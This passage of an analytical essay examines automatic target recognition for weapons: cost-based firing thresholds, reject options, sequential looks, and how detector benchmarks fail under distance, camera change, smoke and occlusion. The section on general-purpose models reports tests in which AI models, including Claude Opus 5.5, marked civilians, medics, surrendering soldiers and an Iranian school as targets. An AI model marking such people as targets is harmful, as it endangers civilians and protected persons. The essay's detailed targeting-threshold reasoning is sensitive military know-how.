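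Vestner acknowledges a more basic objection, that a person's life should not be given a numerical value. But any threshold below certainty accepts some wrong shots in return for fewer missed targets, whether or not the ratio is written down. Writing it down at least allows others to dispute it. The law also limits what the ratio can justify. Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that states may weigh military disadvantages when they decide which checks are feasible, but that no military disadvantage makes it lawful to attack civilians deliberately.

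### Withholding an answer

A system can withhold its answer instead of choosing "hostile" or "not hostile", and in 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when it should. If every error has a loss of 1 and every withheld answer a loss of c, the expected loss is 1 − p for answering "hostile" and p for answering "not hostile", where p is the probability that the target is hostile. The system minimizes its expected loss by answering "hostile" when p is above 1 − c, answering "not hostile" when p is below c, and withholding its answer otherwise. If c is 0.2, it withholds its answer when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

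The band shifts when the costs are unequal. If C_wrong is 20, C_missed is 1 and the cost of withholding is 0.5, the system answers "hostile" only above 0.975 and "not hostile" only below 0.5. The threshold for "hostile" is higher than the earlier 0.952 because withholding now has a lower expected cost than either answer in doubtful cases.

Withholding a declaration is useful only if another step follows, such as a check by an operator, a second sensor or a better view. Without one, a non-declaration has the same effect as holding fire.

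ATR researchers have adapted the idea to avoid stating costs outright. Laine and Bauer (2008), in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, note that the cost of confusing hostile targets with friendly vehicles may be high but is hard to quantify. Laine's 2005 dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, instead looks for the thresholds that find the most targets within set limits on errors and withheld answers. It analyses the confusion matrix both along the rows, as engineers do, and down the columns, as a soldier would. The results changed with the base rates, the limits and the number of looks the system had to take. Someone still has to choose the limits, and a stricter limit on errors amounts to a higher C_wrong.

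Chow's rule does not prevent the system from misclassifying a vehicle that belongs to none of its classes, because such a vehicle can still score high on one of them. Turnbaugh (2009), in *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, therefore adds a separate detector for such targets to a classifier that can also withhold a decision. He reports that it identified these targets in radar data.

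A system that withholds uncertain answers often withholds correct ones too. Suppose a system that must always answer identifies 90 of 100 vehicles correctly. It is then allowed to withhold its 30 least certain answers, which include 8 of its 10 errors. It now answers 70 times and is right 68 times, or 97%, but it has lost 22 correct answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. If a withheld answer is worth nothing, this is worthwhile only when a wrong answer is at least 2.75 times as bad as losing a correct one. A claim of 97% accuracy therefore means little without the share of cases in which the system withheld an answer.

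The cases the system declines are mostly the smoky, dark and half-hidden ones, so its record comes from the easy images and the operator gets the hard ones. On the smoky road, a flag had only a 20% probability of being correct. A well-calibrated system that reported only flags would never reach 0.95 there on a single look. This would be correct behavior, but it would make the system useless to anyone who bought it for use in smoke.

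### Taking another look

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a sequential test for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The test multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio after each look, and stops when the odds rise above an upper limit or fall below a lower one. For given error rates, no other test needs fewer looks on average. This holds as long as the looks are independent, meaning that, for an object of a given kind, an error in one look does not make an error in the next more likely.

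On the smoky road, four flags in a row would each multiply the odds by 4.67, raising them from 1-to-19 to about 25-to-1. The probability is then 96%, enough to pass the 20-to-1 threshold. At ten frames a second, this takes less than half a second.

It is also wrong, because consecutive frames through one cloud are not independent. The same patch of smoke hides the same wheels, the vehicle has hardly turned, and the same network repeats whatever mistake it made a tenth of a second earlier. If all four frames are effectively the same image, four flags provide no more evidence than one, and the true probability is still 20%.

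A milder case is more realistic. Suppose 10% of the harmless objects look like a tank through this cloud, so the system flags them in every frame, while other false alarms occur at random. Suppose it also flags the same 70% of hostile objects in every frame. More frames filter out the random false alarms but not the persistent ones, so even an endless run of flags has a likelihood ratio of only 0.70/0.10, or 7. The probability that the object is hostile never rises above 27%.

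In low light, photon noise differs from frame to frame, so a second look at a dim but unobstructed target adds information. In smoke, a second look helps when the view has changed, for example because a gap has opened, the vehicle has turned, or a sensor in another waveband has a clearer path. Two sensors can still share a cause of error, such as a wall in front of both. Laine varied the correlation within and between sensors and found evidence that reducing it may improve ATR performance. Simonson's *Probabilistic fusion of ATR results* proposes a statistical method for combining outputs that may be dependent, which did better than several alternatives in a brief simulation. However, the method relies on estimates from training data, so it could correct too little for dependence caused by smoke that those data don't include.

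### When waiting is dangerous

At short range, a hostile tank may fire during the second look. With C_wrong still at 20, C_missed at 1 and p at 0.97, just above the threshold, firing now has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. Waiting for a look that would settle whether the tank is hostile has an expected loss of 0.97 × q, where q is the chance that a hostile tank shoots first during the delay, assuming that is as bad as missing it. Waiting is therefore better if q is below about 62%. If C_wrong is only twice C_missed, the limit falls to about 6%. If the next look is through the same smoke and would reveal nothing new, waiting adds risk without any benefit.

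While another useful look is still available, the certainty required before firing should be higher than the cost threshold, C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed), because the system could learn more first. As the deadline approaches, the required certainty falls to that threshold. Only a change in the costs can lower the threshold itself, for instance because the crew is in danger.

Legal writing tends to treat urgency and danger together. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* describes a sliding scale on which a commander with time and good intelligence may need near certainty, and quotes a US Army lawyer's view that a soldier with little of either needs much less. The formula supports this lower standard when the danger is real, but not when the only problem is haste. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*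 (2026) similarly argues that, legally, a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

### The probabilities must be right

All of these rules assume that p is accurate. If the system reports 0.96 and the true figure is 0.90, it will fire under the 20 to 1 rule, although firing has an expected loss of 2 and holding fire only 0.9. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) summarises work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

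*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the system only has to determine whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it doesn't matter whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But a threshold of 0.95 leaves little room above it, and an overconfident system can easily put p above the threshold when it is below.

The probabilities must also be right for the place and weather in which the system operates. If half the vehicles in a classifier's training images were hostile, a flag might correctly indicate a 95% chance that a vehicle is hostile. On a road where 1 vehicle in 20 is hostile, the same flag indicates a 50% chance in clear air and 20% in smoke. Calibration tests can check whether a network's confidence scores follow such changes. Testers can measure error rates in smoke before a system goes into service, but not what share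 of the vehicles on a particular road will be hostile. That share can change within an hour if a friendly column takes a wrong turn or civilians start to leave a town.

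## Benchmark tests on recorded images of military vehicles

The error rates used to set a firing threshold have to come from tests, and the cheapest is a benchmark, a fixed set of recorded images with known answers. Other researchers can repeat the test exactly, which is impossible with a field trial. But the result describes only those images, while anyone who relies on the system needs to know how it will do on new ones.

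### The US Army's desert recordings

The US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate (NVESD) filmed military and civilian vehicles in a desert, and the Pentagon's Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC) makes the recordings available to researchers. The cameras recorded mid-wave infrared and visible light at distances from 1 to 5 kilometres, in steps of 500 metres, by day and by night. At each distance the vehicle drove in a circle at 10 miles per hour, so the camera filmed it from all sides. Each video lasts one minute and has 1,800 frames. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) calls this the largest public thermal data set for ground-based military systems.

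The results for YOLOatr show how much a score from these recordings depends on the choice of test images. YOLOatr is a version of YOLOv5, a predecessor of the YOLOv8 detector, modified mainly to find objects only a few pixels across. It was trained on a combined set of day and night images of four vehicles at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 kilometres. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 0.996 on other frames from the same four distances, but 0.377 at 3 kilometres. It takes about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, so speed would not be an obstacle at short range.

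| Vehicle | AP at 1–2.5 km | AP at 3 km | Precision at 3 km | Recall at 3 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-72 | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.699 | 0.618 |
| SUV | 0.994 | 0.393 | 0.562 | 0.373 |
| Pickup | 0.995 | 0.163 | 0.278 | 0.435 |
| Wheeled armoured vehicle | 0.996 | about 0.33 | – | – |
| All four | 0.996 | 0.377 | 0.512 | 0.44 |

The 0.33 for the armoured vehicle is calculated from the mean and the other three results. At 3 kilometres, about 72% of the boxes labelled "pickup" were wrong, as were about 30% of those labelled "T-72". Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank did best because it is larger and gives off more heat.

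The vehicles' smaller size in the images explains little of the drop. A vehicle at 3 kilometres looks only 17% smaller than at 2.5 kilometres, and the training images covered a 2.5-fold range of sizes. In another comparison in the same paper, YOLOatr was trained on images taken at 5 kilometres and scored 0.995 at night and 0.883 by day at that distance. So either the images at 3 kilometres hold enough detail and the network had not learned to use it, or the scores at familiar distances are too high, and probably both.

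The scoring rule may account for part of the loss. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an intersection over union of exactly 0.5 with the true box, the minimum for a correct detection. For a vehicle nine pixels wide, that shift is three pixels.

Other networks have failed after a similar change in distance. Safdar and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cuellar and Mahalanobis, in which detectors had to find a vehicle but not identify it. YOLOv3, an early version of the same family, was trained at 4 to 4.5 kilometres and scored 95.9% at those distances, but 3.5% at 5 kilometres. Mask R-CNN, another standard network, fell from 93.7% to 1.3%. MTINet, which Cuellar and Mahalanobis designed to find moving vehicles in video, reached 95% at 5 kilometres. Motion seems to be a more dependable clue than appearance when the distance changes, but it can't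 be used to find a parked tank.

The YOLOatr paper has several inconsistencies. For the unmodified YOLOv5 at 3 kilometres, it gives an mAP of 0.263 in a table and 27.1% in the text. Only the table's figure fits the stated gain of 11.4 percentage points. The fourth vehicle is a BRDM-2 scout car in the description of the method and a BTR-70 troop carrier in the results. The paper also reports 85.5% for YOLOatr at 2.5 to 3.5 kilometres after training at 1 to 2 kilometres. This is harder to explain, because the result is far better than the 37.7% at 3 kilometres even though the change of distance is bigger. The 85.5% appears beside a study that the paper describes as mainly about detection, so it may measure how well YOLOatr finds vehicles rather than how well it names them. The paper gives no false alarm rates, and its abstract mentions the 99.6% but not the 37.7%.

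### Why neighbouring frames inflate the score

Test images should be new to the network, but a frame from a video used in training is nearly identical to frames the network has already seen. A vehicle travelling at 10 miles per hour moves 15 centimetres between consecutive frames, and its outline, temperature and background stay practically the same.

The Army's collection has one thermal video of each vehicle at each distance by day and one by night. When Safdar and colleagues trained and tested at the same distances, their test frames therefore came from the same videos as their training frames. They do not say how they divided the frames. If they picked 70% at random for training, about 91% of test frames (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) would have at least one immediate neighbour, a near-copy, in the training set.

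A network can do well on such a test by memorising the videos. Each video shows a single type of vehicle, so anything peculiar to it, such as a row of bushes or a camera setting, is a clue to the vehicle's type. A network that has learned to associate one pattern of bushes with the pickup will label the pickup correctly in the neighbouring frame, but it will lose that clue when the pickup drives its circle somewhere else. The published scores do not show whether YOLOatr learned such clues, and a test on frames from the same videos could not reveal it.

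Keeping whole videos out of training removes near-copies of the test frames, and keeping whole locations out also removes shared backgrounds. The 3-kilometre test used unseen videos but kept the same type of camera, desert setting and types of vehicle. Even so, a change of half a kilometre in distance cut the score by more than half. Because many frames are near-copies, thousands of them provide far less evidence than thousands of separate encounters would.

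### Images that no public model has seen

Public images raise another problem, because a detector's original training data may include them. The European research project STORE avoids this by sharing its recordings only among its partners. The partners filmed T-72s, T-62s, other armoured vehicles and civilian cars at a military site in Fontevraud-l'Abbaye, France, and at a testing facility near Kongsberg, Norway.

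In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 of these videos. The detectors were trained mainly on everyday photographs, so the researchers had them detect only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". RT-DETR achieved the highest mAP, 0.293.

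The score of 0.293 is lower than YOLOatr's at 3 kilometres, although the task was much easier because the detector only had to label a T-72 as a vehicle. The two results come from different images and can't be ranked precisely, but 0.293 is a poor score for telling people from vehicles.

The researchers also gave each detector extra training on VisDrone, a set of civilian images that drones recorded over Chinese cities and suburbs. The table shows scores for the largest version of RT-DETR before and after this training. The scores by viewpoint use the usual overlap requirement of 0.5. The scores by size are lower because they are averages over ten overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, and large ones more than 96 × 96.

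| Training | From the air | From the ground | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.187 | 0.297 | 0.077 | 0.250 | 0.549 |
| With extra drone images | 0.258 | 0.219 | 0.081 | 0.198 | 0.397 |

The extra training improved results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground. An update that helps in one role can therefore do harm in another, and a buyer would discover this only by testing both. Object size made the biggest difference. No detector reached 0.10 on small objects seen from the air, while every detector with its original training reached at least 0.41 on large people and large vehicles.

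The difference between viewpoints is harder to interpret because all the aerial videos came from France and all the ground videos came from Norway, where there was snow. The scores therefore mix the effects of viewpoint, place and weather. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that the aerial images contain smaller objects.

Some of the errors would hardly matter to a soldier. The people who marked the images included a tank's gun barrel in its box, and the detectors sometimes left it out. If the barrel takes up a quarter of the true box and the detector's box fits the rest exactly, the overlap is 0.75. The detection then counts as correct under the usual rule but wrong under four of the ten requirements in the stricter score.

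Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their results fit that conclusion but don't test it, because they did not train any of the detectors on such images. A system with that training would probably do better at Fontevraud. Given YOLOatr's result at 3 kilometres, it is unclear how well such a system would do at a third site.

### Finding the conditions that cause errors

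In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO looked for an automatic way to find the conditions in which a system fails, which an average score does not show. One of their data sets contains 289 pictures of military vehicles, taken from three public videos from Ukraine. Someone had already located each vehicle, so the classifier only had to choose its type, such as armoured personnel carrier, truck or self-propelled artillery. The classifier was a public model that matches images to written descriptions and had no extra training for the task. It correctly classified 81% of the pictures from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third.

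The method for grouping errors first turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. It subtracts the average list for that type of vehicle, so what is left mostly describes the surroundings, and then groups pictures with similar lists. A language model looks at ten pictures from each group and describes in five terms what they have in common. If the classifier does badly in one group, the description should explain why.

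The Ukrainian pictures formed six groups, with 46 pictures left over. Accuracy was 44% in the worst group and between 79% and 100% in the others. The worst group contained only 57 of the 289 pictures but about half of all the errors. Accuracy over the whole set works out at roughly 78%, which does not show how poor the results on the second video were.

Almost every picture in the worst group came from the second video, which had low image quality. The group's description listed "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" but not image quality. Another group's description included low contrast, motion blur and occlusion, yet the classifier classified all 15 of its pictures correctly. Grouping the pictures therefore showed where the classifier failed, but an operator could not have used the groups' descriptions to judge when to distrust it.

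Alblas and colleagues found that the groups largely matched the videos the pictures came from, which were already known. When they added two larger sets, for a total of 2,197 pictures of military vehicles, most of the 22 groups contained pictures from only one set. The method worked better on photographs of dogs, which have more varied surroundings. It found a small group of blurred pictures with cluttered backgrounds, in which a dog-breed classifier was right 71% of the time, compared with 90% overall.

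In the Ukrainian set, the lists were consistently similar for pictures from the same video, but not for pictures of the same type of vehicle. This supports the suspicion about neighbouring frames, since a network can easily learn whatever is peculiar to a video.

The 45% cannot be attributed to image quality alone, because the videos also differ in their vehicles and surroundings. Experiments that degrade the same images can separate these causes. The pictures also come from videos that were already public, so the classifier may have been trained on them, which would make even the 45% too favourable.

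### Changing the camera

A new camera can have much the same effect as a new distance. The clearest evidence comes from *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection*, the study that linked thermal crossover to missed drones, though it covers small drones rather than ground vehicles. The study trained the same detector on different public data sets and tested each version on all of them, using separate videos for training and testing. It counted a box as correct at an overlap of a quarter, a lenient rule that suits tiny targets.

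One of the data sets contains recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec. On InfraTec images, a detector trained on that camera scored an mAP of 0.690, while one trained on FLIR images scored 0.459. On FLIR images, the InfraTec-trained detector scored 0.614, close to the FLIR-trained detector's 0.625. The cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the sensor.

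Larger changes in conditions lowered scores further. One of the sets, LRDDv3, shows heat in false colours. A detector trained on it scored 0.418 on its test images, while detectors trained on greyscale images scored at most 0.095 on the same images. But the detector trained on LRDDv3 scored 0.746 on the two-camera set, higher than the 0.685 scored by a detector trained on that set. A change of conditions can therefore raise or lower a detector's score, and its score on its own data does not predict which.

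Better training data improved scores more than a better network did. Seven networks trained on the same data scored between 0.648 and 0.759 on one set of test images. A single network, trained separately on different sets of data, scored between 0.131 and 0.747 on those images.

The mAP can also hide a failure that would be obvious in use. One of the detectors had an mAP of 0.543 on the InfraTec images after training on another data set, but it missed 93% of the drones when the confidence threshold for reporting one was 0.25. Average precision depends only on how detections are ranked, and the detector ranked many drones above false alarms but gave most of them scores too low to report.

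Even on new videos from the data set it was trained on, this detector missed 54% of the drones, and 3% of its reports were false. Another network had the lowest miss rate on that set, 42%, but 37% of its reports were false. The first detector missed 12% of drones over water and 64% of those in front of buildings, although scenes with buildings made up 43% of its training images.

Some failures came from the recording. In one video, the camera's automatic contrast control changed the brightness of the whole picture, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible. In another, the detector mistook letters in the camera's on-screen display for drones. A benchmark with a different camera might not reveal either problem.

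### General-purpose models

Some general-purpose AI models can mark objects in pictures on request without having been trained to recognise targets. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test in which such models searched drone and satellite images for people and targets, and often marked civilians. Vals, an evaluation company, tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

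Many of the drone images were artificial scenes of a battlefield in eastern Ukraine. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that some models repeatedly marked civilian vehicles, ambulances and medics treating the wounded. They also marked journalists in press vests and soldiers with their hands up. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify two small children and four adults who were civilians or surrendering soldiers.

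Albeu reports that in the drone scenes, Kimi K3.1 Pro chose at least one target of any kind in 79% of trials and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 71%, so these figures are not error rates.

The satellite test gives a clearer rate. Vals used images from 2024 and 2025 of a primary school in Minab, Iran, which a US strike hit in February 2026. The images show a wall between the school and a military compound. Vals counted the school as marked if a model's box covered the building or its point fell inside the outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Claude Opus 5.5 marked it in 22 of 32 standard trials (69%), according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. OpenAI's models marked it in none of theirs.

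All 32 trials involved the same building, so 69% is not the model's error rate for schools in general. The error resembles treating every T-72 as hostile, because a building's outline does not show who uses it. But the surroundings offered clues, including the wall and, in one image, a playground with children.

According to Albeu, Vals says the test does not measure targeting accuracy in real combat or on live drones, where such models are still too slow to be useful. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* notes that the models were commercial versions, which may differ from any that the companies supply to armed forces. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the test assesses image recognition rather than competence in a real operation. The company also says today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

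### Smoke and closer targets

The tests on vehicles and drones provide strong evidence that a high score in one set of conditions does not carry over to another. They involve different sensors, targets and networks, and several of the drops in score are too large to explain by chance or the details of scoring. Benchmarks provide hardly any evidence about smoke or about targets closer than those in training.

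None of these benchmarks gives a separate score for images with smoke. The STORE videos include snow and rain, and one set of drone recordings includes fog, but the published results do not separate the effects of weather from those of place, viewpoint and target. In *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems*, d'Acremont, Fablet and colleagues (2019) warn that engine smoke can partly hide a vehicle from an infrared camera. Alblas and colleagues list smoke among the conditions that can degrade a classifier. Half a kilometre of extra distance cut YOLOatr's score by more than half, so thick smoke could plausibly do as much harm, but we cannot calculate its effect from these results.

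The Army's recordings start at 1 kilometre, and researchers who use them to test a change of distance usually train on near vehicles and test on far ones. A vehicle that comes round a corner 150 metres away presents the opposite problem. The good scores for large objects in the STORE images may not apply to vehicles at close range, because "large" there starts at 96 × 96 pixels, while the tank in the earlier example was 1,150 pixels high at 20 metres. Unlike a network trained only on distant vehicles, the STORE detectors had also been trained on everyday photographs, in which people and cars often fill much of the frame.

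The detector tested in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection* missed 34% of drones roughly 16 to 32 pixels across and 69% of those roughly 32 to 96 pixels across. The paper attributes the higher miss rate to the training data, in which drones of the larger size made up at most 1% of the marked examples. A detector of military vehicles might likewise miss more targets at sizes that are rare in its training data.

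## Experiments with real and simulated smoke, darkness and occlusion

Benchmarks mix the effects of weather with those of place and distance. An experiment can keep the scene the same and change only the smoke, the light or the visible part of the vehicle. Some researchers release real smoke or film in real fog, which is expensive and hard to repeat. Others alter clear images on a computer, which is cheap, but the result depends on how realistic the alteration is.

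### Measured smoke on an Army test range

*UG2+ Track 2* (2019), a computer vision competition, used more than 7,000 annotated traffic-camera images of real haze. Such collections did not record the haze's thickness, so nobody could relate a detector's errors to it.

*A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (Narayanan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which US Army generators covered a test range with fog oil, a smoke that obscures visible light. Red lasers (625 nanometres) measured the cloud's transmittance, which fell from 100% to below 1% during the trials. The contrast on black-and-white boards among the targets provided a second measurement.

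The A2I2-Haze data set pairs many of its smoky images with clear images of the same scene. A drone filmed from heights of 15 to 50 metres, and a remotely driven robot filmed from inside the smoke with a camera 0.6 metres above the ground. The objects included cars, vans, pickups, mannequins, barrels and barriers. The Army's desert recordings, by comparison, start at 1 kilometre.

Narayanan and colleagues tested how well four standard detectors found the vehicles in 119 drone images and 200 robot images, then repeated the test after using seven programs that try to remove the smoke. The table gives AP at the usual overlap requirement of 0.5. The "cleaned" columns give the lowest and highest scores among the seven programs.

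| Detector | Air, smoky | Air, cleaned | Ground, smoky | Ground, cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CenterNet | 0.693 | 0.696–0.778 | 0.693 | 0.679–0.730 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.553 | 0.544–0.731 | 0.580 | 0.580–0.687 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.538 | 0.533–0.681 | 0.455 | 0.455–0.534 |
| YOLOX | 0.499 | 0.459–0.516 | 0.287 | 0.286–0.441 |

These are poor scores for finding ordinary vehicles at close range, and the choice of detector made a large difference. On the same robot images, CenterNet scored more than twice as high as YOLOX, which often mistook the small contrast boards for vehicles. Other small objects with sharp light and dark edges, which are common on a battlefield, could cause similar errors.

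The smoke's contribution to the difficulty is unknown, because every test image was smoky and there is no clear-air score for comparison. Narayanan and colleagues also do not give separate scores for thin and thick smoke, although they had the laser measurements, and annotators had marked the haze at each object as light, medium or heavy.

Without that breakdown, the averages depend heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles in thin smoke and 20% in thick smoke. It would find 65% of them in a test with 60% thin smoke and 40% thick smoke, but about 43% in a test with 30% thin smoke and 70% thick smoke. At a transmittance of 1%, the tank in the earlier brightness example would differ from its background by half a grey level, so including many such images would lower any detector's score.

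The labelling method also affects the scores. Objects in the robot images were so hard to see that the researchers used the robot's position to calculate where each one should appear, then corrected the boxes by hand. Failing to detect a hidden vehicle could therefore count as a miss. Annotators marked the drone images by eye, and if they left out vehicles they could not see, the drone scores are too high.

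The experiment used only two backgrounds, grass and concrete, and included no military vehicles. The annotated robot images show a single arrangement of objects. Narayanan and colleagues point out that two lasers measure the smoke only locally, which matters when the smoke is patchy. Even so, the experiment is a rare test of detectors in real, measured smoke at short range.

### Cleaning the image before detection

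A haze-removal program estimates what the scene would look like in clear air. The best results on A2I2-Haze came from Cycle-DehazeNet, which Narayanan and colleagues designed. It raised Faster R-CNN's score on drone images from 0.553 to 0.731. But they made the program focus on the four corners of each image because they had noticed that the smoke in their images lay mostly near there. It may help less when the smoke is in the middle, in front of the target.

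Cleaning the images sometimes made detection worse. Five of the seven cleaning programs lowered YOLOX's score on drone images. One of them, SRKT, lowered it from 0.499 to 0.459, but raised it from 0.287 to 0.430 on robot images. A good result for one combination of detector, program and viewpoint is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HazyDet*, found that haze-removal programs improved detection much less in real fog than in simulated haze. They collected 600 drone images in real fog and added simulated haze to 11,000 clear ones. They trained Faster R-CNN only on clear drone images, then tested it with nine haze-removal programs. On average, the programs raised its mAP by 0.025 in simulated haze but only 0.003 in real fog, where three of the nine lowered it.

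The difference from the Army experiment may come partly from training. Narayanan and colleagues cleaned the training images as well as the test images, so their detectors could learn what a cleaned image looks like. The detector in *HazyDet* was not trained on cleaned images, so its training had not covered any artefacts that the cleaning left behind.

In *HazyDet*, the quality of a cleaned image was a poor predictor of detection. C2PNet produced the images closest to the clear originals, pixel by pixel, but raised the detection score in real fog by only 0.009. RIDCP ranked seventh of nine programs on pixel similarity but raised the score by 0.027, more than any other.

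Tests that look only at image quality are of limited use for judging recognition. *SmokeBench* (2025) is designed to test smoke removal rather than recognition, but its method is nearly ideal for measuring the effect of smoke. A fixed camera records a scene from clear air until a smoke machine has completely hidden the background, and the researchers keep one frame every two seconds. Running a detector on those frames would show when it starts to fail.

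Cleaning smoke from an image may also harm identification, which these detection tests do not measure. If smoke has erased the details that distinguish two vehicles, a cleaning program can only fill in details typical of its training images. The vehicle might then be easier to find but look like the wrong type.

### Simulated haze compared with real fog

*HazyDet* allows a direct comparison between simulated haze and real fog. The simulation uses the same equation as the earlier brightness example, and software estimates the distance to each part of the picture. Faster R-CNN, trained on clear images, scored 0.395 in simulated haze and 0.215 in real fog. Testing only in simulation would have overstated its score in real fog by nearly a factor of two, though some of that gap could come from the two sets showing different scenes.

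The gap also depended on the type of vehicle. DeCoDet, the detector that Feng and colleagues designed, scored 0.605 for cars in simulated haze and 0.550 in real fog. For trucks the score fell from 0.340 to 0.219, and for buses from 0.619 to 0.392. Fog may hide the details that distinguish a truck from other vehicles. But trucks and buses were also rare in the real training images, so the detector had fewer examples from which to learn how they look in fog.

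Simulated haze was sometimes harder than real fog. YOLOv3, an older detector, scored 0.361 for cars in simulated haze and 0.523 in real fog, so a tester cannot predict a real score by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated one.

Testing only on simulated haze can also hide an improvement. Feng and colleagues trained a detector called VFNet in two stages, first on simulated haze and then on 400 images of real fog. This raised its score in real fog from 0.256 to 0.356 but left its score in simulated haze at 0.495. The real images helped far more than any haze-removal program in the same paper.

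However, natural fog is often fairly even across a scene, while battlefield smoke is patchy. The fog results give reason to distrust simulated smoke, but not a way to correct it.

### Thermal cameras in smoke and haze

The drone and the robot in the Army experiment also carried thermal cameras, but Narayanan and colleagues analysed only the visible images. Fog oil would have been a favourable test for thermal cameras, because it is meant to block visible light. The Army's generators can also release materials that obscure infrared or radar, so a thermal camera that worked in fog oil might not work in other smokes.

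*Edge-Cloud Collaborative Multimodal Dehazing for UAV Vision* (Zhao, Luo and Wu, 2026) compared detection in visible and infrared drone images as haze thickened. Accuracy fell faster in the visible images. The conference slides of the same title show visible detections collapsing as transmittance falls to 0.20, while the detector still finds the same targets in the infrared images.

This result agrees with physical theory but may not be independent evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues scored their restored images against clear originals, which suggests they added the haze by computer. If so, they also had to choose how much haze to add to the infrared images, and a small amount would guarantee a good result. For real urban fog, they report image-quality measures, which *HazyDet* found to be poor predictors of detection performance.

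*SmokeSeer* (2025) includes real drone recordings made with a county fire department, using a visible-light camera and a thermal camera side by side. The researchers give no numerical scores for these recordings because they could not establish what the scene looked like behind the smoke. They list other difficulties, including wind-blown smoke, motion blur and imperfect alignment between the two cameras.

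Thermal and visible images are harder to align at short range. Suppose the two lenses are 5 centimetres apart, each pixel covers 0.1 milliradian, and the images line up for distant objects. The two images of a vehicle would then be a quarter of a pixel apart at 2,000 metres and 25 pixels apart at 20 metres. Software can correct this offset using the distance to the vehicle, but if the distance estimate is wrong, the hot engine in the thermal image could appear beside the vehicle in the visible one.

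None of these experiments tested imaging radar through smoke.

### Partly hidden vehicles

Smoke, walls and trees can hide part of a vehicle, and it matters which part they hide and in what pattern. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested this at TNO on nine models from the CLIP family, which match images to written descriptions. They used photographs of 18 types of vehicle, including the T-62, T-72, T-90, Leopard 2 and M1A2 tanks, with about 30 test images of each type.

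The researchers covered between 0% and 100% of each image with grey pixels, in steps of 5% and in five patterns. They summarised each result as the average accuracy over all these levels divided by the accuracy on unaltered images. A model whose accuracy fell steadily to zero would score 50% on this measure. The table gives the results for one of the better models, which correctly classified 81.0% of the unaltered images.

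| Pattern | What covers the image | Share of accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | Dots 1 to 3 pixels across | 60.4% |
| Rain | Nearly vertical streaks | 62.2% |
| Grid | Random squares from a 10 × 10 grid | 76.7% |
| Slide | A block that grows from the left | 78.8% |
| Bars | Six vertical bars | 81.1% |

Snow and rain reduced the model's accuracy the most. With about 80% of the image covered, bars lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, to about 59%, and rain lowered it by 60.2 points, to about 21%. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

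A likely explanation is that large blocks leave some parts of the vehicle untouched, while fine dots and streaks damage every part. Maps of the image areas that influenced one model's answer support this. When a block covered part of the vehicle, the answer still depended on the visible parts, but when rain covered only 20% of the image, the answer began to depend on the background.

The percentages refer to the whole image, not the vehicle, so a block growing from the left may cover only background at first. This could make the slide pattern look less harmful than it is. It does not explain why bars did the least harm, since they cover the whole width of the image evenly.

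The paper describes the grid pattern as dispersed in the method but as contiguous in the results. Counting it as dispersed reduces the gap between the two groups from about 18 percentage points to 14, so the main finding does not depend on this choice.

The type of network also mattered. Two of the older models, a convolutional network and a transformer, had the same low accuracy of 34.8% on unaltered images. Under snow, the convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbouring areas, kept 38.2% of that accuracy. The transformer, which can relate distant parts of the image from the start, kept 60.0%.

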